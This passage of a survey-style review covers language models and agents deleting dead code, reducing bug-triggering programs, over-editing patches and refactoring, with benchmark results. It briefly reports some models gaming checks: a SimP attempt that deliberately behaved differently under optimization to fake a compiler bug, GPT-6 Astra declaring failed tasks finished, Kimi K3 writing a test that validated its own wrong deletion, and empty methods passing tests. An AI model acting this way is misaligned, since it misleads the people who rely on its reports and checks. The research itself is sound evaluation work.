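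DCE-LLM's F1 scores were 94.0% for unused code and 96.7% for unreachable code, compared with 41.0% and 64.0% for GPT-4o. F1 here combines precision (the share of flagged samples that belong to the class) and recall (the share of samples in the class that the tool flags), so it is a different measure from the F1 in the hand-trimmed comparison.

DCE-LLM's 94% score measures its agreement with Vulture and IntelliJ on whether code contains something unused. The two checkers would score 100% by construction, and DCE-LLM also learns their mistakes. The score for unreachable code measures how well it recognizes artificial patterns, which may not resemble unreachable code in real projects. The labels for these patterns are also open to doubt. One pattern contains `assert a > 0` followed by a branch on `a < 0`, but Java ignores assertions by default, so that branch is reachable in an ordinary run.

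Neither score measures whether a deletion was safe. CodeBERT without the language model scored 93.5% and 96.6%, so the language model adds almost nothing to these figures. Its contribution is the repaired code, but the evidence for the quality of those repairs is thin. Three programmers compared 40 repairs by DCE-LLM with those of other models and preferred DCE-LLM's, accepting a repair if it kept the same function and removed all the dead code.

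A more important limit for anyone cleaning up a codebase is that CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less). Chen and colleagues therefore apply the technique only to dead lines, not dead methods, because whether a method is dead depends on every file that might call it.

### Keeping only a bug alive

Most published work on models that delete code comes from program reduction, which means shrinking a program that triggers a bug. Programmers first used delta debugging for this task. The bug is usually in a compiler, which crashes on the program or miscompiles it. These programs often come from automatic generators and run to thousands of lines, nearly all irrelevant to the bug.

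This promise is much easier to keep than the one debloating makes. A reducer has a script $\psi$ that returns yes if the bug is still there, and its output $P'$ is correct if $\psi(P')$ is yes. A debloater can only test a sample of the wanted inputs $K$, so a candidate that passes every test may still fail on other inputs in $K$. Lin and colleagues say that reduction techniques do not carry over directly to debloating because of this difference.

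The difference suits language models because a wrong rewrite wastes one trial and does no other damage. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the first reducer on this idea, *LPR*, with GPT-3.5 as the model. Perses, a conventional reducer that uses the language's grammar to avoid producing invalid code, first shrinks the program to a size the model can handle. The model then lists the places where a particular rewrite might apply, such as loops that could be unrolled, and rewrites them one by one. It gives five answers each time, and LPR keeps the smallest that passes the check. Perses then runs again, and the two alternate until the program stops shrinking.

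In one example, three nested loops combine every element of a 7 × 5 × 7 array. Perses cannot simplify the loops, because removing any of them makes the bug disappear. The language model writes out all 245 steps as separate statements, and Perses then deletes all but the one that triggers the bug.

On 20 C programs averaging 94,487 tokens, Perses alone left 248 tokens and LPR left 106. C-Reduce, a reducer with many hand-written rules for C, left 86. LPR left fewer tokens than C-Reduce on Rust (148 against 202) and JavaScript (34 against 43), for which C-Reduce has no special rules. Results varied between runs, and on one Rust program LPR averaged 414 tokens with a standard deviation of 274.

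A model without such a loop does much worse. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) tested the related task of shortening an input that makes a program fail, and a model given one attempt succeeded on only 40% of the bugs. In *SimP*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a large program that behaved differently at two optimization levels of the compiler GCC and asked for a shorter one that triggered the same compiler bug. One of the model's attempts used a built-in macro to detect whether optimization was on and deliberately behaved differently when it was, so the outputs differed even though the compiler had done nothing wrong. Their check rejected this program, but a check that only compared outputs would have accepted it.

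SimP uses Perses until progress slows, then avoids the slow phase by having the model study why the program triggers the bug and write a smaller one from scratch. On one GCC bug, LPR took 20 minutes to cut the program from 51,000 tokens to 390, and another 38 minutes to reach 110. SimP was on average 1.75 times as fast as existing reducers, with results of similar size and model costs under $0.50 per program.

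*Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more freedom by letting an agent choose its own edits, provided it first states the reason for each. The surrounding software runs the check and keeps the best program so far, so the agent cannot accept its own work. On a bug in the Clang compiler, the agent removed a variable after noticing that it always held 165 and was therefore always true in a condition. The final program had 49 tokens, compared with 68 for C-Reduce and 82 for LPR. A second agent then turns successful edits into fixed rules that later runs can apply without a model. Across 90 programs in C, Rust and JavaScript, the results were 36% to 39% smaller than those of the best competitor, and the system is the first to beat C-Reduce on C.

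Program reduction can preserve a security vulnerability instead of a compiler bug. Voskanyan's (2026) master's thesis, *Vulnerability-Preserving Program Reduction for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures using LLM-Based Reduction*, reduced 25 C source files with publicly known vulnerabilities. After each edit, a script rebuilt the project, repeated the attack and checked that the crash report still showed the required evidence. Mechanical deletion alone removed 91.4% of the lines on average, compared with 94.6% when edits by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were added and 97.9% for C-Reduce.

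The thesis also reports 99.7% precision and 97.2% recall, measured against C-Reduce's deletions. The precision is high partly because C-Reduce deletes almost everything, and a tool that deleted lines at random would score around 98%. Voskanyan notes that the method preserves evidence of the exploit but does not establish that the reduced program is equivalent to the original.

### Newer models, harder promises

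The newer experiments on ordinary code show how well current models delete code when they must keep nearly everything else. Their tasks differ from those of LEADER and DCE-LLM, so the results do not show how much those two would improve with a 2026 model.

For *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026), Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues collected 200 real changes to Python and JavaScript files in which developers only deleted code. They picked the hardest ones, each with at least three separate places to cut. A model gets the complete file and a short request, and succeeds if it removes everything the request covers and leaves the rest intact. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%. The best open-weight models reached 65% to 67%, and Qwen3-30B only 18%.

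About 70% of the failures across the twelve models were false retentions, but the balance changes with newer models. GPT-4.1 left required deletions undone in 114 tasks and failed 14 others despite deleting everything it should. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 20 and 32, and most of the 32 involved deleting too much. This is a mixed improvement for someone who wants to keep a program working, because a false removal may cause a bug, while leftover code is a nuisance.

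Explicitly telling the models to delete code and avoid workarounds hardly changed their success rates. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped all five models tested this way, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 97.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the time, mainly because it deleted beyond the given lines or added code of its own. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added deletion examples to a small model's training data, its incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks. About half of that drop became successes and the other half spoiled edits.

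In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require an agent to find the code it should delete. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects over the years and put it back into the current versions, keeping only cases where this made at least one passing test file fail. The agent has an hour to clean up and cannot see the tests that will grade it. On average, the correct cleanup deletes 257 lines in 16 files.

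GPT-6 Astra did best, passing all tests in 23% of the 200 tasks, although it deleted 76% of the lines it should have. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21.5%, GLM-5.3 17.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 13.5% each, and two Qwen models 9.5% and 1%. The study included no Claude or Gemini model. GPT-6 Astra submitted its work as finished in all 154 tasks it failed. DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the better Qwen model more often ran out of time.

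In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed before the cleanup, so the researchers could check whether agents broke them. Agents did so in 115 of the 791 runs, about one in seven. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also made failing tests pass, so counting only newly passing tests would have suggested progress.

RepoClean is harsher than most real cleanups in that the restored code breaks the program. Ordinary leftover code is usually harmless, so an agent can miss a little of it without doing damage. But the breakage also gives the agent a clue that something is wrong, which real dead code would not.

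### What each oracle lets through

The results are hard to compare partly because each experiment decides differently whether a deletion was right.

| Experiment | What has to survive | Oracle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Wanted features | Original program's output on a set of tests | Faults on commands outside the set |
| DCE-LLM | All behavior | Labels from other tools; programmers' judgment of 40 repairs | Errors in the labels; faults that only running the code would show |
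| LPR, SimP and the agent by Zhou and colleagues | One compiler bug | Script that looks for the bug | Another bug with the same symptom |
| Voskanyan | One security hole | Repeated attack and crash report | Another cause with the same report |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Everything outside the request | Comparison with the developers' deletion | Mistakes in the developers' own change |
| RepoClean | The project's current functions | The project's tests | Untested behavior; leftover code |

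Ordinary tests are especially poor at detecting code that should have been deleted. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 bug-fixing tasks that developers had solved mostly by deleting code, and added a check that fails if that code is still present. Four models passed the original tests in 86 of 136 attempts, but only 57 of those also passed the new check. Some of the other 29 may be acceptable solutions that keep the old code for a reason, but the tests don't show whether they are.

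An agent can also write a test that passes because of its own mistake. In a RepoClean task based on explainshell, a tool that explains Unix commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. Assuming the method was unnecessary, it then wrote a test that checked whether the method was gone. That test passed, and a project test that called the method failed. LEADER's model also writes tests, but LEADER runs them on the original program to find out which code they use.

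## Measurements of unneeded code in agents' patches

Coding agents also add code that somebody may later have to delete. The usual evidence is the size of their patches (the sets of changes they submit). *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared 28 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects that includes the developers' own fixes. The median system's successful patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' patches.

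Line counts alone don't show how much of a patch is unneeded. To find out, someone has to try removing parts of it. The four systems with the longest patches also most often left test files or scratch scripts in them. The most extreme system's patches were on average about 150 times as long as the developers', and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such files.

### Undoing one block at a time

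Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, did this for 7,660 successful patches, which 18 models wrote using GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI. (All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Their method splits a patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undoes one block and reruns the task's tests, then does the same for each other block. A block is needed if undoing it makes a test fail, and the patch's necessity score is

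$$NP = \frac{\text{needed blocks}}{\text{all blocks}}$$

In their example, a date parser raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check of the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. The fix is the only block that makes the test fail when undone, so the score is 1/4.

A patch that scores 1 is 1-minimal, like the output of ddmin. But undoing only one block at a time can miss unneeded code. If an agent adds a pointless function in one block and a call to it in another, undoing the function alone breaks the call, so the function counts as needed.

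On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. The ratio falls to 1.09 without test files, and to 0.86 when counting only code, without documentation, settings or comments. Goel and colleagues count all test edits as "extra edits", along with the unneeded blocks, because the benchmark replaces test files before grading, so undoing a test edit never changes the result. Tests make up 61% of these extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting the rest.

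Many of the added tests are useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This figure is low partly because a patch with a single code block always counts as having no unneeded code, since undoing its only change undoes the fix. Half of the developers' patches have only one block. Pooling the blocks from all patches gives about 26% unneeded for agents and 33% for developers.

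### How much the answer depends on the tests

It is unlikely that a third of what experienced developers wrote was pointless. More probably, the tests don't exercise it. Goel and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write extra inputs for the blocks that the tests did not need. They ran these inputs on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. The comparison between agents and developers changes with the rule for using the results:

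| A block is needed if undoing it... | Agents' average score | Developers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behavior that the developer's version has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behavior the extra inputs reveal | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The second rule favors developers because it compares their patches with themselves. Any change in behavior counts in a developer's favor, while an agent's block gets credit only if it does what the developer's code does. The third rule favors whoever adds the most behavior, wanted or not. The fairest reading is that agents on these tasks leave about as much removable code as developers, with differences between models. Under the first rule, 11 of the 18 models did better than the developers and three Gemini Flash models did worse.

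The extra inputs also showed that little of the unneeded code is dead. Undoing a block of it changed the program's behavior in 89% of cases, for example by making the program raise an error that the block had suppressed. In 45% of cases the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, which suggests that nobody had asked for what the block did. Before deleting such code, a reviewer has to decide whether anyone wants what it does.

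Patches for longer tasks contain more that can be removed. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, code made up 58% of the extra edits. About 20% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 21.5% for developers. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up patches without the benchmark's hidden tests, which an agent doesn't have while it works. In the first, a program undid every block whose removal left the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passing. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. In the second, a model had to justify each change in the patch and drop those it couldn't. It found 36% of the unneeded code, but 66% of its deletions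 were correct, and fewer than 2% of the patches stopped solving their task.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten finished patches. Across four systems, it reduced the patches from an average of 242% more lines than the developers' versions to 4% more, and the systems solved at least as many tasks as before in nearly every setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same job without special training, also shortened the patches, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

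### Cutting a patch back through its edit history

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIM* that much of the unneeded code is left over from the agent's failed attempts. In one case, SWE-agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel after three rounds of editing and testing. Its final patch changed 21 lines in five places, but only three of those lines were needed, and they matched the developer's fix.

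TRIM uses the record of these rounds to decide what to try removing. It first tries undoing a whole round of edits at a time, then all remaining edits to one file, then single edits. It keeps each removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. In the kernel case, TRIM could drop the first two rounds entirely, because the repair worked without them, and then two of the three edits in the last round. The full version repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more. TRIM cannot split a single edit, so any unneeded code inside one remains.

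On kernel bugs, TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on which of four agents had written the patch. The researchers excluded patches with only one edit. They compared TRIM with delta debugging on the finished patches for one agent. Delta debugging removed about as much but needed twice as many test runs, and one kernel test takes about 30 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash, asked to shorten the patches itself, never averaged more than 13.4%.

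TRIM's only test on the kernel is a script that reproduces the crash. Mathai and colleagues also had a model judge whether each patch was equivalent to the developer's, to see whether trimming damaged repairs. The share of correct repairs changed by less than one percentage point for three agents. For OpenHands it fell from 21.5% to 20.4%. They treat this drop as negligible, but it is a loss of about one in twenty correct repairs.

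The results on SWE-bench Verified suggest much less waste in the code itself. TRIM removed 63.5% of all changed lines, but about 85% of what it removed was scratch scripts and build files. In files that existed before the patch, it removed 20% of changed lines. It left 237 of 327 patches unchanged, and three others no longer solved their task after trimming.

Goel and colleagues disagree with Mathai and colleagues about where unneeded code comes from. They traced each block to the step that last wrote it and found that steps that built the fix had written 83% of the unneeded code, while exploring and debugging steps had written only 4%. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Under TRIM's definition, an early attempt at a fix that the agent never removed is a leftover, but Goel and colleagues may count it as part of the fix. Most of the models Goel and colleagues tested are also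 newer than Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote TRIM's SWE-bench patches. Deleting forgotten debugging lines will probably not shrink a current agent's patches much.

### Code that is needed but already exists

Neither method can find a duplicate. If an agent writes its own version of a function that the project already has, undoing the new version breaks the patch, so the duplicate counts as needed.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures how much existing code agents reuse. It has 75 chains of five tasks in five Python libraries. In each task, or turn, the agent writes a new module, and its earlier modules stay in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions. The reuse rate is the share of existing functions called in the reference solution that the agent's code also calls. The benchmark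 scores the library's functions and the agent's own earlier functions separately.

A function that calls at least three others counts as rewritten if the agent's code calls at least 80% of those others but not the function itself. A chain is "duplicated" from the first turn in which the agent rewrites a function.

Ma and colleagues tested four models, each in two agent programs. Between the second and fifth turns, reuse of the agents' own functions fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, although the instructions listed those functions and encouraged reuse. The agents had opened the source of nearly all of them, so failure to find the code does not explain the drop. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read a function it had written a turn earlier to center values within groups, then wrote the same logic again. Its module passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, while the reference solution, which called the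 old function, had 68.

The share of duplicated chains rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% after the fifth, but this measure is cumulative and can only go up. If every turn carried the same independent 13.8% risk, the share after five turns would be $1 - 0.862^5$, or 52%. The figures therefore show that duplicates accumulate at a steady rate, and the fall in reuse is better evidence that agents get worse as a chain grows. The reuse rate is also imperfect, since a sound solution may need different functions from the reference.

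Pass rates barely changed over the turns. They also did not reflect differences in code reuse when Ma and colleagues varied what they told Qwen3.7-plus about its earlier work. Its reuse rate was 68% when it received a list of its earlier functions, 30% when it received no information, and 29% when it received the complete source code, but the test pass rate was between 70% and 72% in all three cases. The list came with encouragement to reuse functions and the source code did not, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Merging duplicate functions into a shared library afterwards is a separate refactoring task.

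RepoReuse tells agents not to modify existing files, so an untidy module rarely gets in the way later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents build a program from scratch and then extend it as the requirements change. Its 36 problems have three to eight steps each, counting the first build, for a total of 196. The tests at each step also cover the earlier features. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. The share of steps at which agents passed the basic tests fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end.

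The benchmark tracks two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity ($CC$), which counts the independent paths through a function and so grows with every branch. Each function $f$ gets a weight

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

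and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with $CC$ above 10. Suppose a program has one function with $CC$ 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions with $CC$ 2 and 16 lines each. The large one weighs 120 and the small ones 8 each, so erosion is 120/200, or 60%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, partly because the model replaced a standard library call for reading options with its own loop. The loop repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, verbosity fell by roughly a third for three GPT models, but the code generally still got worse with each step. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all tests at only 9.2% of the steps.

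The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues based their 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns detect agents' wasteful code better than people's. The human projects are also mature, while the agents' programs are new.

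### Why the estimates differ

Luo and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used the same benchmark, and both found that agents' patches are a little over twice as long as developers' patches. They disagree about whether tests explain the extra length. In Luo and colleagues' earlier study, two systems, Trae and Lingxi, left no test or scratch files in their successful patches, yet changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers. Goel and colleagues attribute the extra length to tests, and found that agents change slightly fewer lines of code than developers.

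Some of this gap may come from how the two studies average. Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for every task and average the ratios, while Goel and colleagues divide the agents' total lines by the developers' total. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines in one task and 50 in another, and an agent changes 6 and 40. The average ratio is $(3 + 0.8)/2 = 1.9$, so the agent seems to write almost twice as much. The ratio of totals is $46/52$, or 0.88, so the agent seems to write less. Agents that pad tiny fixes but keep larger ones compact would produce both results. Luo and colleagues also count comments and tested older systems.

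The contrast with SlopCodeBench comes more from the task. An agent that fixes one bug in a well-kept project has little room to add bloat, and the existing structure guides it. An agent that extends its own program has to build on whatever it wrote before. The finding that agents leave no more removable code than developers therefore holds for single patches but is weak evidence about a codebase that agents have maintained for months.

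### Does cleaner code help the next agent?

Companies already sell cleanup of AI-written code, and one argument for it is that agents work better in a tidy codebase. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this on six pairs of repositories. Both work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, the code checker whose warnings they used to define "clean". Agents made three of the pairs by degrading clean repositories and three by cleaning up messy ones. The two versions in each pair were meant to behave identically, but the only evidence that they do is that both passed their tests.

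Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each on a cleaner and a messier version of the code, for 660 runs in all. It passed about the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). But on the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The saving is small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Among ten identical runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. The agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 of the 27 tasks designed to be sensitive to cleanliness, and more in the other 11. It saved the most, 10.7% of tokens, on tasks that spanned several modules. It saved none overall on tasks centered on one very complicated function, because the cleanup had often split the function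 into many small ones that the agent then had to find and read.

Cleaning up code did not always make it smaller. All three repositories that agents cleaned up ended slightly larger than before, and only two of the six clean versions were smaller than their messy counterparts. In the Java library BCEL, agents had replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that call about ten named helpers. One of the affected files grew, yet the agent needed 35% fewer input tokens for a task there because it found the right helper directly with a text search. The experiment is therefore better evidence for clear structure than for deleting lines. It did not measure whether the savings would make up for the resources used in the cleanup.

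## Benchmarks of refactoring by models and agents

Refactoring is harder to grade than bug fixing. In a bug-fixing task, at least one test fails at the start and has to pass at the end. A refactoring task usually starts from a program that already passes its tests, so an agent that changes nothing passes them too. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "blindness" in *SWE Refactor Bench*. They note that adding tests doesn't help if the expected answers come from the original program, because that program will pass them all. A refactoring benchmark therefore also needs to check that the agent made the requested change.

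### Merging programs into a shared library

Ma and colleagues found that agents which keep adding modules also keep adding duplicates. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can merge duplicated code. In its benchmark, MiniCode, a model receives several programs and must write one shared library and rewrite the programs to use it. The paper also introduces Librarian, a method for this task.

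Their second check measures simplicity. Token count is an unreliable measure of this because the shortest program is often hard to read. In Perl golf, for example, players compete to write the shortest Perl program, and the winning entries are famously incomprehensible.

Kovačič and colleagues instead use minimum description length, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model (here Qwen 2.5 7B) assigns to the code. With base-2 logarithms, a token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 adds ten. Five predictable tokens at one bit each therefore add up to fewer bits than two cryptic ones at ten bits each. The measure favors code that is short but also looks like code people normally write.

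If $\rho_n$ are the original programs, $\rho'_n$ the new versions and $\mathcal{L}$ the library, the cost of a refactoring is

$$\ell = -\log p(\mathcal{L}) + \sum_n -\log p(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L})$$

provided that every program passes at least as large a share of its tests as before. Otherwise the cost is infinite. The formula prices each program given the library, but not given the other programs. Suppose four programs each contain their own copy of a 200-bit helper, which costs 800 bits in total. Moving it into the library costs 200 bits once, plus perhaps 10 bits for each call, or 240 bits. A library function that only one program uses saves nothing. Unchanged code keeps its original cost, so an agent that does nothing should get a ratio of 1.

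Librarian first looks for programs worth merging. A model describes each program's code, and a clustering algorithm groups programs with similar descriptions. These descriptions work better for clustering than the problem statements, which in programming contests tend to hide the required algorithm.

Librarian then takes the programs in a cluster three at a time. A model picks functions from the existing library that might help. OpenAI's o4-mini then writes eight refactorings of the three programs, each with whatever new library functions it needs. Librarian runs the tests and discards any refactoring that makes a program pass fewer of them. It keeps the remaining one with the shortest description and adds its new functions to the library, where later groups can use them. If it discards all eight, the three programs stay as they are.

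In one example, a program had to arrange the numbers from 0 to $n$ to maximize a certain sum. One refactoring moved nearly the whole solution into a library function, `build_max_beauty_perm`, which hardly any other program could use. Another added `compute_complement`, a one-line function that flips the binary digits of a number, and left the rest in the program. Both refactorings passed the tests, and Librarian selected the second.

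Kovačič and colleagues tested Librarian on ten collections of 30 solutions to contest problems from the CodeContests dataset. It reduced the description length to 53% of the original and the number of tokens to 66%, and the new programs passed 90.67% of their tests. The libraries had about ten functions on average, each used by an average of about five programs, although 38% of the functions were used by only one.

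The pass rate was 6.33 points higher after the refactoring than before, since some of the original solutions were faulty. Kovačič and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it means Librarian changed what some programs do on tested inputs, so it did not strictly refactor them. The cost formula also compares only the share of tests passed, so a rewrite that makes two failing tests pass and one passing test fail counts as an improvement.

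The description-length figure is probably too favorable as well. In all eight collections for which Kovačič and colleagues list results for codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, the pass rate and cyclomatic complexity were identical to those of the original programs, and the token count rose by about 230. That is roughly eight tokens per program, about the length of a line that imports a library. The agent apparently did little more than add such a line, yet its average description-length ratio was 0.87, possibly because the language model scores the new programs after some shared text that makes them easier to predict. Librarian's 0.53 may benefit from the same effect, so the one-third cut in tokens is the safer estimate.

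Other agents did worse than Librarian on the contest programs. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code reached a ratio of 0.77 and passed 84.4% of the tests. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it made the code longer, with a ratio of 1.07. (The published pass rate for that run is 82.5% in one place and 93.9% in another.)

Kovačič and colleagues also found that choosing refactorings by description length lowered token counts and cyclomatic complexity, whereas choosing by either of those did not lower the other measures as well. Four of the researchers compared 19 pairs of refactorings, and their preferences matched description length more often than token count, though token count was a reasonable guide too. Because they were judging their own study and had been instructed to prefer reusable functions, this is weak evidence about what other programmers would choose.

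MiniCode's contest solutions average 87 lines, but it also contains whole repositories generated by language models, small ones of about 200 lines and large ones of about 6,500. Kovačič and colleagues ran only coding agents on these repositories, and did not try Librarian because the agents did so poorly. The description length rose in every collection, to between 1.9 and 9.1 times the original for the small repositories and between 1.2 and 2.2 times for the large ones. In 20 of the 30 listed runs the code still passed every test, so tests alone would not have shown that the cleanup had added code.

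Some agents wrote a plan and then ignored it, or hardly edited the code at all. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that this is because the original code already passes its tests and some agents were rewarded only for correctness in training. Others stopped before refactoring every program. Claude Code once imported a function, `throttle_upstream`, from its new shared library and then defined it again below the import. All these agents ran on models from the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

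### Recognizing the requested refactoring

*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026), which is unrelated to SWE Refactor Bench, uses a conventional tool to check that the refactoring took place. It contains 1,099 refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. Of these, 922 are single operations: extracting a method, moving one to another class, or inlining one (replacing a call with the code it runs). The other 177 combine two operations, such as extracting a method and then moving it.

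RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the syntax of two versions of a file, identified the refactorings. A second tool filtered out commits that also changed something else. Xu and colleagues then kept only refactorings of code that at least one test runs. A model gets the original method, the type of refactoring and the surrounding code. It succeeds if the project compiles, the tests pass and RefactoringMiner detects the requested refactoring in the new version. Without the last check, a model could succeed by leaving the method unchanged.

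DeepSeek-V3, the best of nine models on the full set, produced code that compiled and passed the tests in 554 cases, and RefactoringMiner detected the requested operation in 674. Both happened in only 457 cases, or 41.6%. The model therefore made the requested change but broke the build or a test in 217 cases, more than twice the 97 in which it kept the tests passing without making the change.

GPT-5.1-Codex, the newest model that Xu and colleagues tested, solved 75.5% of a sample of 200 tasks. It succeeded on 138 of 167 single operations but only 13 of 33 combined ones. Because the sample of combined operations is so small, the true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 56%. When the model failed, it usually made only part of the requested change or made a different one.

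Xu and colleagues also paired two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one to write the code and one to review it, which raised the number of successes from 438 to 579. Some of the pair's failures were empty methods that passed every test. The tests ran the code these methods replaced but evidently didn't check what it did.

An older benchmark, RefactorBench, has 100 handmade tasks from nine Python projects. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports that its solutions change 4.3 files on average and that its tests examine the source code without running the program. Such tests catch an agent that does nothing, but a refactoring can pass them and still break the program. Xu and colleagues add that a language model helped choose the tasks, which may favor refactorings that models already find easy to spot.

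### Large changes, with and without instructions

CodeTaste (Thillen et al.) tests much larger changes. It contains 100 refactorings that developers made in 87 open-source projects, across six programming languages. Each refactoring changed 91.5 files and 2,605 lines on average.

No existing tool recognizes changes this varied, so a language model wrote search patterns for each task. Reductive rules match code that the refactoring should remove, so they must match the original project but not the developers' result. Additive rules match code that the refactoring should add, so they must match the developers' result but not the original. In one JavaScript task, developers replaced a central function, `useStoreSelector`, with separate functions for different kinds of data. A reductive rule finds calls to the old function. An additive rule finds calls to any function whose name starts with `use`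 and ends with `Store`, so an agent can choose the middle of the name.

If PASS is 1 when the tests still pass and 0 when they don't, the score for a task simplifies to

$$A = \text{PASS} \times \frac{\text{rules satisfied}}{\text{all rules}}$$

An untouched project satisfies none of the rules and scores 0 even though it passes its tests.

PASS is a looser condition than its name suggests. Because some tests pass or fail at random, Thillen and colleagues ran the tests five times on the original code and five times on the developers' version. An agent's version must have at least as many passing tests as the worst of those ten runs, and no more failing tests. In a project whose results vary a lot, an agent could break something and still meet the condition.

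Agents received detailed instructions in one version of the benchmark and only a short phrase naming the problem area in the other. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 69.6%. Its patches satisfied 89.0% of the rules and passed the tests in 76.0% of tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about two thirds of the rules but passed the tests in only 47% and 43% of tasks. Thillen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole project, whereas GPT-5.2 edited each place individually. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its advantage didn't come from more testing.

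Given only the short phrase, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9%, and no other agent did better. Its score rose to 15.1% when it wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a model with access to the developers' solution picked the one closest to that solution.

The rules measure agreement with one team's decision, and a different refactoring could be just as good, so these low scores don't mean that 92% of the work was bad. Thillen and colleagues don't know how well a second human developer would do. They did find plain mistakes when they read a sample of the patches. Some agents focused on a detail, such as a typo in a class name, and ignored the rest of the problem. Others added a layer of compatibility code to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, which left the project with more code than before.

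### Planted flaws and cleanup checklists

*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds its 294 cases from clean code in seven real Python projects. For each case, an agent edits part of a project to introduce a code smell, a feature of the code that suggests poor design. The edited version must still pass the relevant tests. The seven types of smell include dead code, a class that does too many jobs, and "shotgun surgery", where one conceptual change requires edits in many files. The original human-written code serves as the reference answer.

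The tests check behavior, and a language model judges how well the agent removed the smell. The judge gave the original clean code 0.97 out of 1, so a perfect answer should score about that. The best combination, the agent program Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed all the tests in 94% of cases but scored only 0.50 for smell removal. GPT-5-Mini in the same program passed the tests in 92% of cases and scored 0.33.

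High pass rates partly reflect how little the agents changed. Shotgun surgery cases involve 5.7 files on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited 2.7. Agents had only 20 minutes per task, and many ran out of time. A timeout doesn't lower the pass rate if the agent has changed nothing. The scores for smell removal depend on the judge's opinion, and each combination ran only once. Planted smells may also be easier or harder to remove than ones that build up over years.

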